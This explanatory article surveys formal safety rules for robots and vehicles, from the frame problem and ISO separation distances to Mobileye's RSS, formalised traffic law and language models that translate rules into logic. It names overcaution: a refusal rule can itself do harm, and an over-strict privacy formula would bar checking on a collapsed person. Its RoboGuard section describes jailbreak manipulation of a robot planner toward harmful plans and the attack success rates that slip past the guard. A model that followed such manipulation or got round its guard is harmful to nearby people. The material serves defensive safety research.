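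This is the qualification problem. In a standard example that Thielscher uses, a potato in the tail pipe would prevent a car from starting, but drivers don't check for one. If a clear tail pipe were a strict precondition, a program would have to check for a potato every time, along with countless other unlikely obstacles. Even a driver who checked couldn't be sure that the pipe would stay clear during the walk back to the driver's seat. Thielscher adds that people often can't think of every possible obstacle in advance.

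Specifications depend on similar unstated conditions. Smith imagines a contract for a refrigerator that must keep its contents between 3 and 6 degrees Celsius. A customer might put a running toaster inside, turn the refrigerator upside down or unplug it, and then complain that it is too warm. The contract also doesn't say that the refrigerator mustn't fling objects out when somebody opens the door. People reading the contract fill in these assumptions from common sense, but a program that checks a refrigerator against the specification can use only what is written in it.

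### Deciding what is relevant

Making the model much larger to cover these omissions can leave a robot too busy reasoning to act. Briggs retells a story by the philosopher Daniel Dennett about three robots with this kind of difficulty. The first fails because it misses an obvious consequence of its action. The second considers consequences but spends all its time on irrelevant ones. The third has instructions to ignore irrelevant consequences, and is still busy identifying and recording them when it should be acting.

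The robots in the story have the frame problem in the philosophers' sense, which is wider than the logicians'. The problem is how a system can limit its reasoning to what is relevant when relevance depends on the situation. If a robot takes a cup from a cupboard to make tea, the relevant change is that it can now fill the cup, but if it is cleaning the cupboard, the newly exposed shelf is more relevant. Hubert Dreyfus objected that writing rules for recognising each situation would not solve the problem, because the robot would then need to know which features are relevant to recognising the situation, and so on without end. Fodor argued that there is no limit, in advance, on what might turn out to be relevant.

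One reply is that people also overlook consequences, yet can still do everyday tasks such as making tea. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of beginners at chess, who miss moves even though they can see the whole board. This reasonably supports the claim that a machine with limited reasoning could be intelligent. It is a weaker defence of a safety proof, which was supposed to cover exactly the consequences that people overlook. The encyclopedia also notes that engineers who only want a useful program can ignore the philosophers' problem. Those engineers then have to decide for themselves which consequences to include in the model.

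### Default assumptions and probabilities

Default reasoning is the logicians' main answer to the qualification problem. The program assumes that nothing unusual prevents an action unless it has evidence that something does, and withdraws its conclusion if that evidence arrives later. The robot can then act without checking for every possible obstacle.

A simple version of this idea assumes as few abnormalities as possible, and Thielscher shows that it can give absurd results. Suppose somebody tries to put a potato in the tail pipe and then start the engine. We expect the potato to go in and the engine to fail, which counts as one abnormality. But if the potato mysteriously fails to go in and the engine starts, that also counts as one abnormality, so the program can't rank the sensible prediction above the absurd one. By the same reasoning, a kitchen robot that hung a wet towel over the stove's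 knob could predict that the knob would still turn.

Thielscher's solution treats "this action cannot succeed" as an ordinary property that other events can cause. The program assumes the property is false at the start and changes it only when something causes it to change. The potato now causes the engine to fail, so the program makes the right prediction. But somebody still has to put into the model that potatoes block tail pipes, or that towels block knobs. Thielscher also allows for "miraculous" failures, which occur even though the program has ruled out every cause in its model. This lets the program accept an inexplicable failure, but only after it has happened.

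Whether a default assumption is optimistic or pessimistic also matters. A robot that assumes the kitchen is empty until a sensor detects an adult will err on the safe side, for example by letting dinner go cold. A designer can make a few important assumptions pessimistic in this way, but not all of them, because a robot that assumed every switch was broken would never do anything.

A logical model can list several possible outcomes for an action. In another of Thielscher's examples, a car is parked in a neighbourhood where somebody puts potatoes in tail pipes at random, so waiting either changes nothing or blocks the pipe. A probabilistic model also assigns each outcome a probability, which lets the robot compare risks and decide, for instance, whether a switch that sticks one time in a thousand needs a backup.

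A prohibition like those of Scerri and colleagues still protects only against outcomes that the designer's model treats as possible. The designer could add an outcome called "something unexpected happens" to cover everything else, but would then have to specify which states it can lead to. If it can lead to any state, every action has some chance of leaving the stove on in an empty kitchen, so a strict prohibition rules out every action. If it can lead to only some states, the designer is again listing what can happen. A limit on the total risk would let the robot act, but the designer would have to guess the probability of the unexpected outcome.

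### Asking a person

At Thule, people had information that the warning system lacked, including where Khrushchev was. This is good evidence that a human check can catch an error in a model. According to Smith, engineers can prove little about a system that depends on human behaviour, but if they leave people out to make the proof easier, nobody can correct the system's mistakes.

A person who answers the robot's questions can also mislead it. Briggs develops the soda-can example through several versions of the robot. The first believes everything the operator says, so the operator can fool it by saying that its sensor is faulty and the red tower is really green. The next version trusts its own sensors over the operator. The operator then claims that the tower's owner has given it away, which the robot can't check with its sensors. A third version stops believing an operator who has given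 an unethical order. This defeats the trick but also makes the robot useless to people who had merely forgotten which tower was whose. A child in the kitchen could easily make the first two arguments by saying "Your camera is broken, Mum's right here" and then "Mum said I'm in charge today".

Briggs suggests that before the robot distrusts an operator, it should ask whether the operator knows the rule, realises that the order would break it, and still wants the order carried out. In the sample conversation, the robot points out that going straight would knock down the red tower, and the operator apologises. These questions distinguish a mistake from malice, as long as the robot can judge whether the answers are honest. But the robot can raise the issue only because its model already contains the effect of going straight, so it would not have asked about a tower hidden behind another one.

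The person also has to be ready to answer. Murphy and Woods note that people who operate robots remotely work with a time delay and often a poor interface, and may be tired or overloaded when something goes wrong. As an alternative to Asimov's Third Law, they propose that a robot have enough autonomy to protect itself, provided that it can hand over control smoothly. Designers would list in advance the kinds of situation that call for a handover. This list can be shorter than a list of every possible accident, since "the robot has lost contact with its operator" covers many causes. But the list doesn't cover a situation that the robot classifies as normal.

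### Refusing when unsure

A robot described in The Conversation has a general rule that allows it to refuse an order if carrying it out could cause harm. The rule is useful when the robot can foresee the harm but can't find a way round it. A car should not reverse over a sleeping dog, and a kitchen robot standing behind a chef should not pick up a knife and walk forward.

The rule allows the robot to refuse but doesn't require it to. A requirement would be impractical, because almost any action could cause harm. The designer therefore has to decide how likely or serious a harm must be to justify refusing, and which harms the robot should look for. The robot in the example can refuse to walk forward only if its model connects the knife, the movement and the chef.

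Refusing to act can itself do harm, as when a hospital robot stops just before giving pain relief. If oil is already smoking in the pan, the kitchen robot needs an emergency action, such as cutting the power. Murphy and Woods complained in 2009 that even simple fallbacks, like stopping when a robot loses its satellite position or returning home when it loses its radio signal, had not become standard. They argued that designers can't excuse an accident by calling its cause unpredictable, because disturbances are virtually certain to occur even if nobody can predict a particular one.

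The best argument for refusal is that one fallback can cover many causes that nobody has listed. But something has to trigger the fallback. The robot that detected adults by their heat would mistake a lit stove for an adult without triggering it, because the stove's signal would be clear and steady. A model monitor such as Fulton and Platzer's would help only if the mismatch between model and world appeared in something it measures.

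### Who is responsible for the match

Murphy and Woods object to the First Law mainly because it makes the robot responsible for safety. In law, a robot is a product, and after an accident people look for whoever set it up wrongly or failed to stop it in time. Their alternative First Law therefore applies to people, and forbids them to deploy a robot unless the robot and the people working with it together meet the highest legal and professional standards of safety and ethics. They recommend borrowing safety measures from industries such as aerospace, including checklists, safety officers and black boxes that record what a robot was doing when something went wrong.

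A program can't check this law the way it checks the kitchen rule. But the proof leaves open whether the model is good enough for a particular kitchen. Somebody has to judge that before the robot starts cooking there, and the law addresses that judgment. Murphy and Woods offered their laws to stimulate debate and did not test whether following them reduces accidents.

Much of the evidence for such a judgement comes from use. Smith observes that people usually accept a program because it has worked reliably for some time where they need it, and that a proof is at best extra insurance. A robot's actions also provide feedback that no proof contains. If a robot arm reaches for a wheel on a conveyor belt and closes on nothing, its model of the wheel's position was wrong. Learning this way depends on being able to recover from such mistakes. The owners of the kitchen robot could watch it for several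 months before leaving it unsupervised. Smith was writing about the Strategic Defense Initiative, an American plan to defend against nuclear missiles, which could have been tested realistically only in a nuclear war.

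## Bounded domains in which formal safety rules hold

A factory robot is far easier to test than a missile defence system. Engineers can measure how far it travels before it stops, fence off the area around it and decide who may enter. Under these conditions, a world model can match the world closely enough for a formal rule to protect people.

Four features of a domain make this possible:

- Somebody can list the relevant hazards in advance.
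- Sensors can measure everything that the rule mentions.
- People and machines move within known limits.
- The machine has a safe fallback, such as stopping.

The small water tank used to explain shields had all four, but engineers have to design real domains to have them. Industrial robots are probably the best example.

### Keeping a robot and a person apart

In 2016, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for robots that share a workspace with people. One of its methods is speed and separation monitoring. Sensors track the distance between the robot and each person, and that distance must never fall below the "protective separation distance", Sp, which leaves the robot enough room to stop before it could hit anyone. *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency* gives the formula:

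Sp = Sh + Sr + Ss + C + Zd + Zr

The table explains the terms, with values from *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) for the UR10e arm. The arm moves at up to 5 metres per second, reacts in 4 milliseconds and takes another 100 milliseconds to stop.

| Term | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sh | how far the person walks before the robot has stopped | 1.6 m/s × 0.104 s = 16.6 cm |
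| Sr | how far the robot moves before it starts to brake | 5 m/s × 0.004 s = 2 cm |
| Ss | how far the robot moves while braking | 5 cm |
| C | how far a body part can enter the sensor's field before the sensor detects it | depends on the sensor |
| Zd | error in the person's measured position | depends on the sensor |
| Zr | error in the robot's measured position | 0.05 mm |

The known terms in this illustration add up to 23.6 cm, but the 5 cm stopping distance looks too low. A robot that braked evenly from 5 metres per second to rest in 100 milliseconds would travel 25 cm, which would raise the total to 43.6 cm. An integrator, the firm that assembles a robot installation, therefore has to use stopping distances that match the robot's actual speed.

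The sensor can matter more than the robot. For sensors that monitor a flat field, such as a light curtain, another ISO standard sets C at 8(d − 14) millimetres, where d is the sensor's detection capability in millimetres. If d is 30, this adds 12.8 cm. The example's 4 milliseconds cover only two cycles of the robot's control loop. If the sensor took another tenth of a second to report a person, the person could walk 16 cm further and the robot could move another 50 cm.

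A controller can use the same rule to set a speed limit, as *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) does. Suppose the person approaches at speed h, the system takes T seconds to react and the robot can brake at rate a. If S is the current distance and C now stands for all the uncertainty in sensing, the robot's speed towards the person must not exceed:

√(h² + (aT)² + 2a(S − C)) − aT − h

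Suppose the person approaches at 1.6 metres per second (h), and the robot reacts in 0.1 seconds (T), brakes at 5 metres per second squared (a) and keeps a fixed margin of 20 cm (C). The robot may then move at up to about 2.5 metres per second when the person is 2 metres away, and at up to about 1.2 metres per second when the person is 1 metre away. It must have stopped by the time the person is 36 cm away.

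Some tasks require people to work closer than this. For these, ISO/TS 15066 has a method called power and force limiting, which allows contact if the robot moves slowly enough. If a body part behaves like a spring with stiffness k and can tolerate a force F, the impact may transfer an energy of at most F²/(2k). An arm with a larger effective mass must move more slowly to stay within that limit.

### What the standard leaves to the site

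The second part of the revised ISO 10218, *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), incorporates most of the requirements of ISO/TS 15066. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) compares the 2025 edition with the 2011 edition and reports that the separation formulas are now binding, while the force and pressure limits for 29 body regions remain guidance.

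The standard applies to workplaces where public access is restricted or prohibited and the people allowed near the robot are working adults. The kitchen robot had to recognise an adult by camera, but a factory can check people's ages when it hires them. The standard excludes household, medical and military robots, as well as service robots that the public can approach. It also excludes hazards from robots moving on mobile platforms and from dangerous loads such as molten metal.

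Even within these limits, ISO acknowledges that nobody can list every significant hazard for every installation. For example, a small hot bolt can be more dangerous to handle than a large box of tissues. The standard therefore offers a general list of hazards as guidance, and narrows the domain until somebody can list the hazards of one particular robot, tool, workpiece and layout.

The integrator makes that list by following the general risk assessment procedure in a separate standard, ISO 12100. According to Hartmann and colleagues, the assessment must now cover 22 kinds of task, up from ten, including commissioning, software integration and disposal. The integrator must also consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, and people can disagree about what counts as reasonable.

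The choice of sensor is another local decision. Joe Falco, an engineer at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, told Tech Briefs that safety standards for collaborative robots do not specify how a robot detects a person. His demonstration used laser scanners at ankle height, but he said a camera system or a light curtain could also work.

If the site allows contact, the integrator must measure the forces and pressures involved. The arm's design alone doesn't determine whether contact is safe, because an arm that is harmless with a foam gripper may be dangerous with a blade. ISO therefore avoids the term "collaborative robot" and holds that engineers can validate only a complete application as collaborative.

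The revised standard also covers the systems that enforce the rule. It sets minimum reliability levels for specific safety functions and requires checksums to protect their settings, since changing the recorded stopping distance would change the rule even if its formula stayed the same. Hartmann and colleagues expect the extra measurement and paperwork to raise costs, and perhaps to slow the use of collaborative robots where collaboration isn't strictly necessary, but they offer no data on installations.

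### When a robot cell lacks one of the four features

Suppose the risk assessment overlooks that the gripper could lose a bolt at full speed. The robot could keep the required distance, Sp, from everyone and still hit somebody with the bolt. Adjusting Sp would not reliably prevent this, because the formula covers the robot's movement but not the flight of its load. The site would need a physical guard or a better gripper.

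A measurable quantity can also become unreliable when a site changes its sensors. Bricher and Müller (2025), in *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework*, replaced a laser scanner with a depth camera and neural networks that locate people or parts of their bodies. Their robot slows to a speed at which contact is permissible, so they leave out the stopping distance Ss. The image processing was slow enough that Sh alone could approach 1.4 metres. Methods that locate body parts had a depth error of about 15 cm within 4 metres of the camera, but more than half a metre at 6 metres.

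Even so, the best method cut the time for a screwing task by more than 15 per cent compared with the scanner, because the scanner required a larger safety margin. But in some poses one of the recognition methods failed to detect a person. An undetected person has no measured distance, so a simple program could register nobody as too close and let the robot run at full speed. Increasing Zd would not help, since that term covers errors in a person's position, not failures to detect them. Bricher and Müller tested one person on one task and describe the work as a feasibility study, not a certified safety system.

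The limit on human motion is an assumption too. The formula uses 1.6 metres per second when the person's speed isn't measured. Bricher and Müller use 2.0 for distances below half a metre, presumably because an arm can move faster than a walking body. Someone running at 3 metres per second would cover about 15 cm more than the UR10e example allows before the robot stopped, and could reach it while it was still moving.

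Stopping is usually a good fallback for a robot bolted to the floor, but less so if the robot has already pinned somebody's hand against a table. ISO distinguishes this kind of contact from a brief impact, after which the hand can recoil. When a hand is pinned, stopping prevents the force from increasing but may leave the hand trapped, so the site also needs a way to release it.

### A safe following distance

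No integrator controls who enters a public road. In 2017, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye nevertheless proposed formal driving rules, called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. They wanted a proof of safety because testing alone would take too long. They estimated that human driving causes a fatal accident about once in a million hours. Showing statistically that a self-driving car was a thousand times safer would take about 30 billion miles of driving, and engineers would have to start again whenever they changed the planning software.

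No driver can guarantee to avoid every accident. A car with others in front, behind and on both sides has nowhere to go if one of them swerves into it. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) therefore aims to guarantee only that a self-driving car will never *cause* an accident. This requires assumptions about how badly other drivers can reasonably be expected to behave, which RSS bases on the legal duty of care.

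One of the five principles behind RSS is not to hit anyone from behind. On a single-lane road, the following car must leave enough room even if the car ahead suddenly brakes hard. The minimum gap is:

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/2b − w²/2B

Here v is the rear car's speed and w is the front car's speed. The rear car takes ρ seconds to respond and might accelerate at rate a during that time. It then brakes at a rate of at least b, while the front car brakes at a rate of at most B. If the result is negative, the minimum gap is zero.

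Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second (72 kilometres per hour). The response time is 0.5 seconds, and a, b and B are 2, 4 and 8 metres per second squared.

1. During the response, the rear car covers 20 × 0.5 + ½ × 2 × 0.5² = 10.25 metres and reaches 21 metres per second.
2. It then needs 21²/(2 × 4) = 55.125 metres to stop.
3. The front car stops in 20²/(2 × 8) = 25 metres.
4. The gap must be at least 10.25 + 55.125 − 25 = 40.375 metres, or about 40.4 metres.

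The proof that this prevents rear-end collisions works in cycles, each starting with a safe gap. If the gap becomes unsafe, the rear car may accelerate by no more than a during the response time, and must then brake at b or harder until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. The formula already allows for this behaviour, so the cars can't collide in the meantime. A stopped car must wait for a safe gap before it sets off, which starts the next cycle.

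The method avoids the exponential growth of a product automaton because a car calculates a limit on its own acceleration for each other car separately, then obeys the strictest limit. This would not work with every set of rules. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that if a car also had to speed up when another car approached quickly from behind, that duty could conflict with its duty to brake for the car ahead.

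When two cars approach each other in the same lane, the gap between them must cover both stopping distances. If both cars had the values given above for the rear car, they would need a gap of about 131 metres. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formally verifies the distance rules for following and oncoming cars, but treats the two cases separately and assumes that a car must stop and change gear before it can reverse direction.

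### When the braking assumption is wrong

The formula uses a guaranteed minimum braking rate for the rear car, which the car may not achieve on a wet or icy road. The table shows what happens if the rear car keeps the 40.4-metre gap, calculated on the assumption that it can brake at 4 metres per second squared, and the car ahead then brakes at 8.

| Rear car's actual braking | Gap it needs | Result with a 40.4-metre gap |
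|---|---|---|
| 4 m/s² | 40.4 m | stops in time |
| 3 m/s² | 58.8 m | hits the stopped car at 10.5 m/s |
| 2 m/s² | 95.5 m | hits the stopped car at 14.8 m/s |

Losing a quarter of the braking force turns a safe stop into a collision at 38 kilometres per hour. The car's calculation would continue to classify the gap as safe until the car tried to brake.

The assumption about the front car can also fail. If that car hits a fallen tree and stops almost instantly, the rear car needs 65.4 metres to stop. With a gap of 40.4 metres, it would hit the wreck at about 14 metres per second, even with perfect brakes. An engineer could avoid this by assuming that the front car may stop instantly, but then every car would have to treat moving traffic as stationary, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say would prevent a normal flow of traffic.

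They therefore want regulators to choose the values, which could differ between robotic and human drivers and on wet or icy roads. A regulator who allowed a smaller value of B would accept more crashes in exchange for smoother traffic. The theorem shows exactly what the regulator is choosing, but it doesn't determine which values to choose.

The other features are also weaker on the road than in a factory. The proof covers motion planning and assumes that the car knows where other road users are, so an unseen car creates the same problem as the unseen worker. The list of hazards must grow with the domain, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues extend their simple case to lane changes, junctions, pedestrians and hidden areas.

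Braking is only a partial fallback because other drivers may be following too closely. If one of them hits the RSS car, the rules assign responsibility to that driver, so the guarantee still holds even though the RSS car's passengers have been in a crash.

### Turning traffic law into temporal logic

RSS formalises a general duty to take care, while other researchers have worked from the text of traffic regulations. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll, 2020) covers German rules for passenger cars on dual carriageways. It first narrows the domain by leaving out pedestrians, cyclists, breakdowns, indicator lights, road signs and poor visibility.

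They divided each rule into a premise, which determines when it applies, and a conclusion, which specifies what the driver must do. They then added the negation of each exception to the premise. The ban on overtaking on the right, for example, becomes roughly:

always ((ordinary lane ∧ ¬dense traffic ∧ (¬built-up area ∨ motorway)) → ¬passes on the right)

An "ordinary lane" here is one that is neither an acceleration lane nor a lane that diverges from the main road. A car "passes on the right" when it is behind another car, then to its right, then in front of it. Temporal logic suits this rule because detecting a pass requires checking the order of the cars' positions over time.

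The researchers formalised six rules. Five of them require a safe distance to the car ahead, a safe gap behind when changing lanes, a speed advantage when overtaking, no acceleration while being overtaken, and alternate merging where a lane ends. They left lane-choice and right-of-way rules to later work.

Several legal terms needed an interpretation before a program could test them:

| Legal term or duty | What the program checks | Basis |
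|---|---|---|
| Overtaking | passing another vehicle, with or without a return to the original lane | a court ruling |
| "Substantially higher" speed | a difference of at least 10 km/h | court rulings about lorries |
| Dense traffic | at least eight other vehicles within 20 metres | the researchers' choice |
| Being overtaken | another vehicle is on the left and within 3 metres | the researchers' choice |
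| Moving back to the right as soon as possible | the driver does not move back before the gap is safe | a deliberate relaxation |

The formal rule in the last row changes the legal requirement itself. The law requires drivers to move back promptly, but the formal rule only forbids moving back too early. A car that stayed in the left lane indefinitely could therefore break the law without violating any formalised lane-choice rule.

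Formalising the rules also exposed a conflict in the law. Traffic on the main carriageway has the right of way, but where a lane ends, drivers must let others merge in turn. The regulations do not make merging an exception to the right of way. Esterle and colleagues call on legislators to clarify this, since a program that enforced both rules literally could have no action that satisfies both.

Another project, involving a vehicle manufacturer and a law firm, formalised 111 German rules relevant to motorway driving. *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms* (2023) describes how the project's developers dealt with vague terms. They wrote each rule twice, once to detect clear compliance and once to detect clear violations. If a gap of 60 metres is certainly sufficient and one of 20 metres certainly isn't, a gap of 40 metres can trigger neither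 detector, which leaves the case for a person to judge. This method preserves the uncertainty in the law, but a car that has to act immediately would need to treat such cases as forbidden or accept some risk of breaking the law.

Researchers have since formalised traffic rules for intersections as well as dual carriageways. *Predictive Traffic Rule Compliance using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cites a 2022 formalisation by Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff. Vehicles meet in more ways at intersections, so the designer has more exceptions and priorities to reconcile.

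### How often recorded drivers broke the rules

Esterle and colleagues converted their formulas into finite-state automata and ran them on recordings of real traffic at merging points in Germany and China. They judged both sets of drivers by the German rules.

About 1 per cent of the vehicles in the German recordings broke the merging rule, compared with more than 2 per cent in the Chinese ones. Drivers failed to keep a safe distance from the car ahead about 8 per cent of the time in Germany and 4 per cent in China. In both countries, roughly one lane change in four left too little room for the car behind.

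These figures depend heavily on the definitions. Esterle and colleagues found many more unsafe distances than an earlier study had, because they included the driver's reaction time. They also used early results to correct their predicates, reasoning that a rule nearly everybody breaks is probably written wrongly. They had not yet measured how often the automata raised false alarms, so the one-in-four figure may reflect dangerous driving, an overly strict formula or both.

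If the formula is right, a car that follows it should refuse many gaps that human drivers accept, and may wait a long time to change lanes in heavy traffic. If the formula is too strict, refusing those gaps delays the car without making it much safer.

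## Language models that translate rules into logic

Esterle and colleagues needed court rulings and their own judgement to turn six traffic rules into temporal logic, and the German motorway project involved a law firm. Experts have to repeat much of this work for every new domain. Since about 2023, researchers have tried using large language models for it. These are neural networks trained on large amounts of text, and they can also write formal notation. The model receives a rule in English, often with a description of the scene, and writes formulas. A conventional program then checks the robot's plan against them. The check is needed to catch mistakes in the plan, which usually comes from another language model that nobody can verify.

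### Translating rules with an expert's help

An early system of this kind is the "safety chip" that Yang, Raman and colleagues (2023) describe in *Plug in the Safety Chip*. A designer writes constraints in English, such as "you have to turn on coffee machine before picking up the book". The language model GPT-4 finds the phrases that refer to things, matches them to symbols in a fixed vocabulary, and translates the pattern of the sentence. The result here is:

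¬is_grabbed(book) W is_switchedon(coffee_machine)

W means "weak until". The robot must not hold the book until the coffee machine is on, and if the machine never comes on, the robot must never hold the book.

An expert then checks the formulas, and a program combines them into one automaton. Before each action, a monitor uses the automaton to test whether the action would break a rule. If so, the monitor blocks the action, and a language model explains the problem to the planner, which tries again. In one example, a robot had to deliver a book to a bookshelf under ten constraints. The planner needed four corrections to produce an acceptable plan, which included turning on the coffee machine, delivering some mail and visiting a statue.

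The expert has to notice small differences. Yang and colleagues give the example "Don't pick up pie before putting fish in fridge", but their formula uses the ordinary "until", which also requires the second event to happen, so a robot that never touches the pie would still have to put the fish away. The formula also refers to a freezer instead of a fridge, which is harmless only if the simulated kitchen doesn't have both.

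Yang and colleagues tested the system on 20 household tasks in simulated homes, with one to five constraints per task. In one set of tests, the constraints covered only the order in which the robot entered four rooms. In the other, they also covered objects.

| System | Rooms: no rule broken | Rooms: task completed | Objects: no rule broken | Objects: task completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner without the rules | 38% | 90% | 30% | 94% |
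| Planner with the rules in its instructions | 56% | 100% | 56% | 100% |
| Safety chip, unchecked formulas | 84% | 76% | 94% | 88% |
| Safety chip, formulas checked by experts | 100% | 98% | 100% | 98% |

The last two rows isolate the effect of translation errors, which led to violations in up to 16 per cent of runs. The errors also stopped the robot from completing some tasks, presumably because a wrong formula can forbid a necessary action.

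The 100 per cent follows largely from the design of the test. The simulator supplied the truth value of every predicate, and a run counted as safe if it never entered a state the automaton forbids, which the monitor prevents. Another test used a real four-legged Spot robot among 23 objects and landmarks, and assumed correct formulas and no mechanical failures. With the safety chip, the robot again broke no rules, while a planner with the rules in its instructions obeyed them in only 34 per cent of runs, and in none once there were more than five rules. These results come from just two tasks, but they suggest that adding rules to a planner's instructions is a poor way to enforce them.

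### Following one rule from English to a verdict

The rules in the safety chip name particular things, such as the book. Many safety rules are more general, and somebody has to work out what they require in a particular place. In *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025) used a language model for this too. Their system, RoboGuard, checks a wheeled robot's plans before the robot carries them out.

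The designer supplies rules in English and a list of the robot's functions, such as goto(region) and inspect(object). The robot supplies a map as a graph of regions it can drive to and objects it can reach from each region. The experiments used three rules: respect people's privacy, do not harm anyone, and stay away from hazardous areas.

In one example, a malicious user manipulates the planner into proposing a plan that would endanger people. The map shows a person in a region called ground_21. The table shows how the system processes the rule against harm at each stage.

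| Step | What happens | What the step relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the rule | The designer writes "Do not harm anyone". | human judgement |
| Mapping | The map places a person at ground_21. | learned perception on a real robot; the researchers' own data in simulation |
| Translation | The language model GPT-4o reasons that the robot could collide with the person, and writes: always ¬goto(ground_21). | learned |
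| Building the automaton | A program converts the formula into an automaton. | guaranteed |
| Planning | A separate language model proposes going to ground_21 and exploring it. | learned, but the check does not depend on it |
| Checking | A program runs the plan through the automaton, and the plan fails. | guaranteed |

Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the checking stage always returns something that satisfies the formulas, whatever the planner proposes. They acknowledge that this makes the robot safe only if the formulas express what the designer meant. If the translator had left out the person at ground_21, the theorem would still hold and the robot could drive there.

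The translator receives only the rules, the functions and the map, not the user's request, so a user cannot manipulate it directly. A manipulated planner can still propose a harmful plan, but that plan has to pass the check.

RoboGuard is meant to follow the original plan as closely as the rules allow. However, the published algorithm returns either the whole plan or the safety formula, so when it rejects a plan, the robot gets a restriction but no revised plan. The safety chip handles unintentional mistakes better because its explanations help the planner find an alternative.

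### Errors in the formulas

Because the translator's output is explicit, people can check it for mistakes. In the same example, the translator turned the rule about hazards into a formula that forbids going to construction_1, but the map calls that region construction_area_1. This may be a misprint. The formula is grammatical but has no effect, because the map has no region called construction_1. Another formula happens to keep the robot out of construction_area_1.

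A less obvious gap is that the formulas can miss the indirect effects of actions. According to its description, the function inspect also drives the robot to the region where the object is. In another example, a person is standing on sidewalk_2, and the translator forbids going there. But it doesn't forbid inspecting a bench there, so a plan to inspect the bench would satisfy the printed formulas and still bring the robot to the person. The function goto also chooses its own route, while the formula restricts only the destination. Weld and Etzioni's requirement to list every effect of an action therefore applies again, but now the translator has to account for the effects each time it writes a rule.

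To prevent the robot from blocking a doorway, the translator wrote:

always (goto(doorway_1) → eventually ¬goto(doorway_1))

This is a response property without a deadline, so the robot could block the doorway for an hour before leaving and still satisfy the formula. The formula is even weaker when read literally, because its symbols stand for actions, not positions. Any later action other than goto(doorway_1) satisfies it, including answering a question while still in the doorway.

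### How often unsafe plans got through

Ravichandran and colleagues tested RoboGuard on seven kinds of harmful behaviour, from entering a restricted area to deliberately hitting a person. They worded the request for each behaviour in ten ways and tried each wording on maps of three environments, which gave 210 trials for each method of attack.

The planner nearly always refused direct requests for harm, even without RoboGuard. Automatically generated manipulations produced harmful plans in 92.3 per cent of trials without RoboGuard and 2.3 per cent with it. In the hardest test, where the attacking program also had access to the map and the formulas, 5.2 per cent of attacks succeeded, a result not covered by the paper's headline figure of "below 3%".

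The researchers attribute the remaining failures to the translator. The trials support this conclusion because the maps were assumed to be accurate and the checker enforces whatever formulas it receives. Some failures involved rules about the order or timing of events, and others occurred when the translator had to recognise that an ordinary tool, such as a hammer, can also be a weapon.

The translator's reliability depended heavily on how the researchers used it. In one set of environments, 4.3 per cent of attacks succeeded when the model wrote out its reasoning before each formula. Without this step, 12.8 per cent succeeded, and also making the model's output more random raised the figure to 25.7 per cent. An engineer therefore has to retest the translator after even a small change to its settings, although the theorem about the checker still holds.

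RoboGuard also allowed every harmless task, but each setting had only ten, mostly requests to find, count or inspect things. The formulas can still be too strict. In one example, the privacy rule led the translator to forbid inspecting any person, which would stop the robot from checking whether someone who had collapsed was hurt. The researchers removed the privacy rule for a simulated disaster response, where RoboGuard let through 2.5 per cent of the attacks.

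Ravichandran and colleagues also tested RoboGuard on a real Clearpath Jackal, a small four-wheeled robot that built its map from a camera and a laser scanner. All 35 manipulated requests produced harmful plans without RoboGuard, and none did with it. This is useful evidence that the method works with real perception, but 35 trials without a failure are statistically compatible with a failure rate of up to about 8 per cent. The researchers also think their simulated scenes were harder.

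The real robot starts with an empty map, so the translator has no people to write rules about. In one run, RoboGuard therefore let the robot explore freely, then added a restriction when a person appeared on the map. If the perception software had missed that person, no formula would have mentioned them. Ravichandran and colleagues list the need for an accurate map as a limitation and say that perception needs its own safeguards.

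### Measuring translation separately

RoboGuard's translator determines what a general rule requires in a scene and writes that requirement in logic. Other studies measure only the translation into logic. In *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI*, Schön, Banse and colleagues (2026) count a translation as correct only if it is logically equivalent to a reference formula, and a program can check this equivalence.

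They compared large language models running in data centres with a small translator that a robot can carry. Their translator chooses from fixed answers to questions about the instruction. For "Visit street 5 while ensuring you never enter parking lot 2", it answers that there is a place to visit and a place to avoid, then picks the two places. A fixed program assembles the answers:

eventually street_5 ∧ always ¬parking_lot_2

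For sentences with more deeply nested conditions, another version builds the formula symbol by symbol, starting from the outermost operator. Both versions always produce a grammatical formula, but it may have the wrong meaning.

| Test | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Small translator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions with numbered places and objects | 91.0% | 88.5% | 80.0% |
| Sentence structures absent from the training data | 74.0% | 73.3% | 66.3% |
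| Commands for a mine rover | 97.2% | 96.2% | 95.4% |

The best results come from the most restricted domain, the rover, which has 36 fixed predicates. Every command combines up to three requirements from eleven families that the researchers defined in advance. In the second row, where the structures are unfamiliar, the best model gets about a quarter of the formulas wrong.

Accuracy on single sentences can also overstate how reliably a translator handles a whole set of rules. If a translator gets 97.2 per cent of sentences right and its errors are independent, it has about a 75 per cent chance of translating ten rules without a mistake.

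Schön and colleagues distinguish errors caused by a limited choice of formulas from errors in choosing among them. In the first test, their translator can express 674 of the 678 reference formulas, or 99.4 per cent, yet only 80 per cent of its answers are correct. Nearly all the errors therefore come from how it learned to choose formulas, and giving it more kinds of formula would hardly help.

A translator could also decline to answer when it is likely to be wrong. *SCP-NL2TL* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) estimates how reliable each formula is in two ways. One language model translates the formula back into English, and another compares the result with the original instruction. The system also repeats the translation five times and counts how many results are equivalent.

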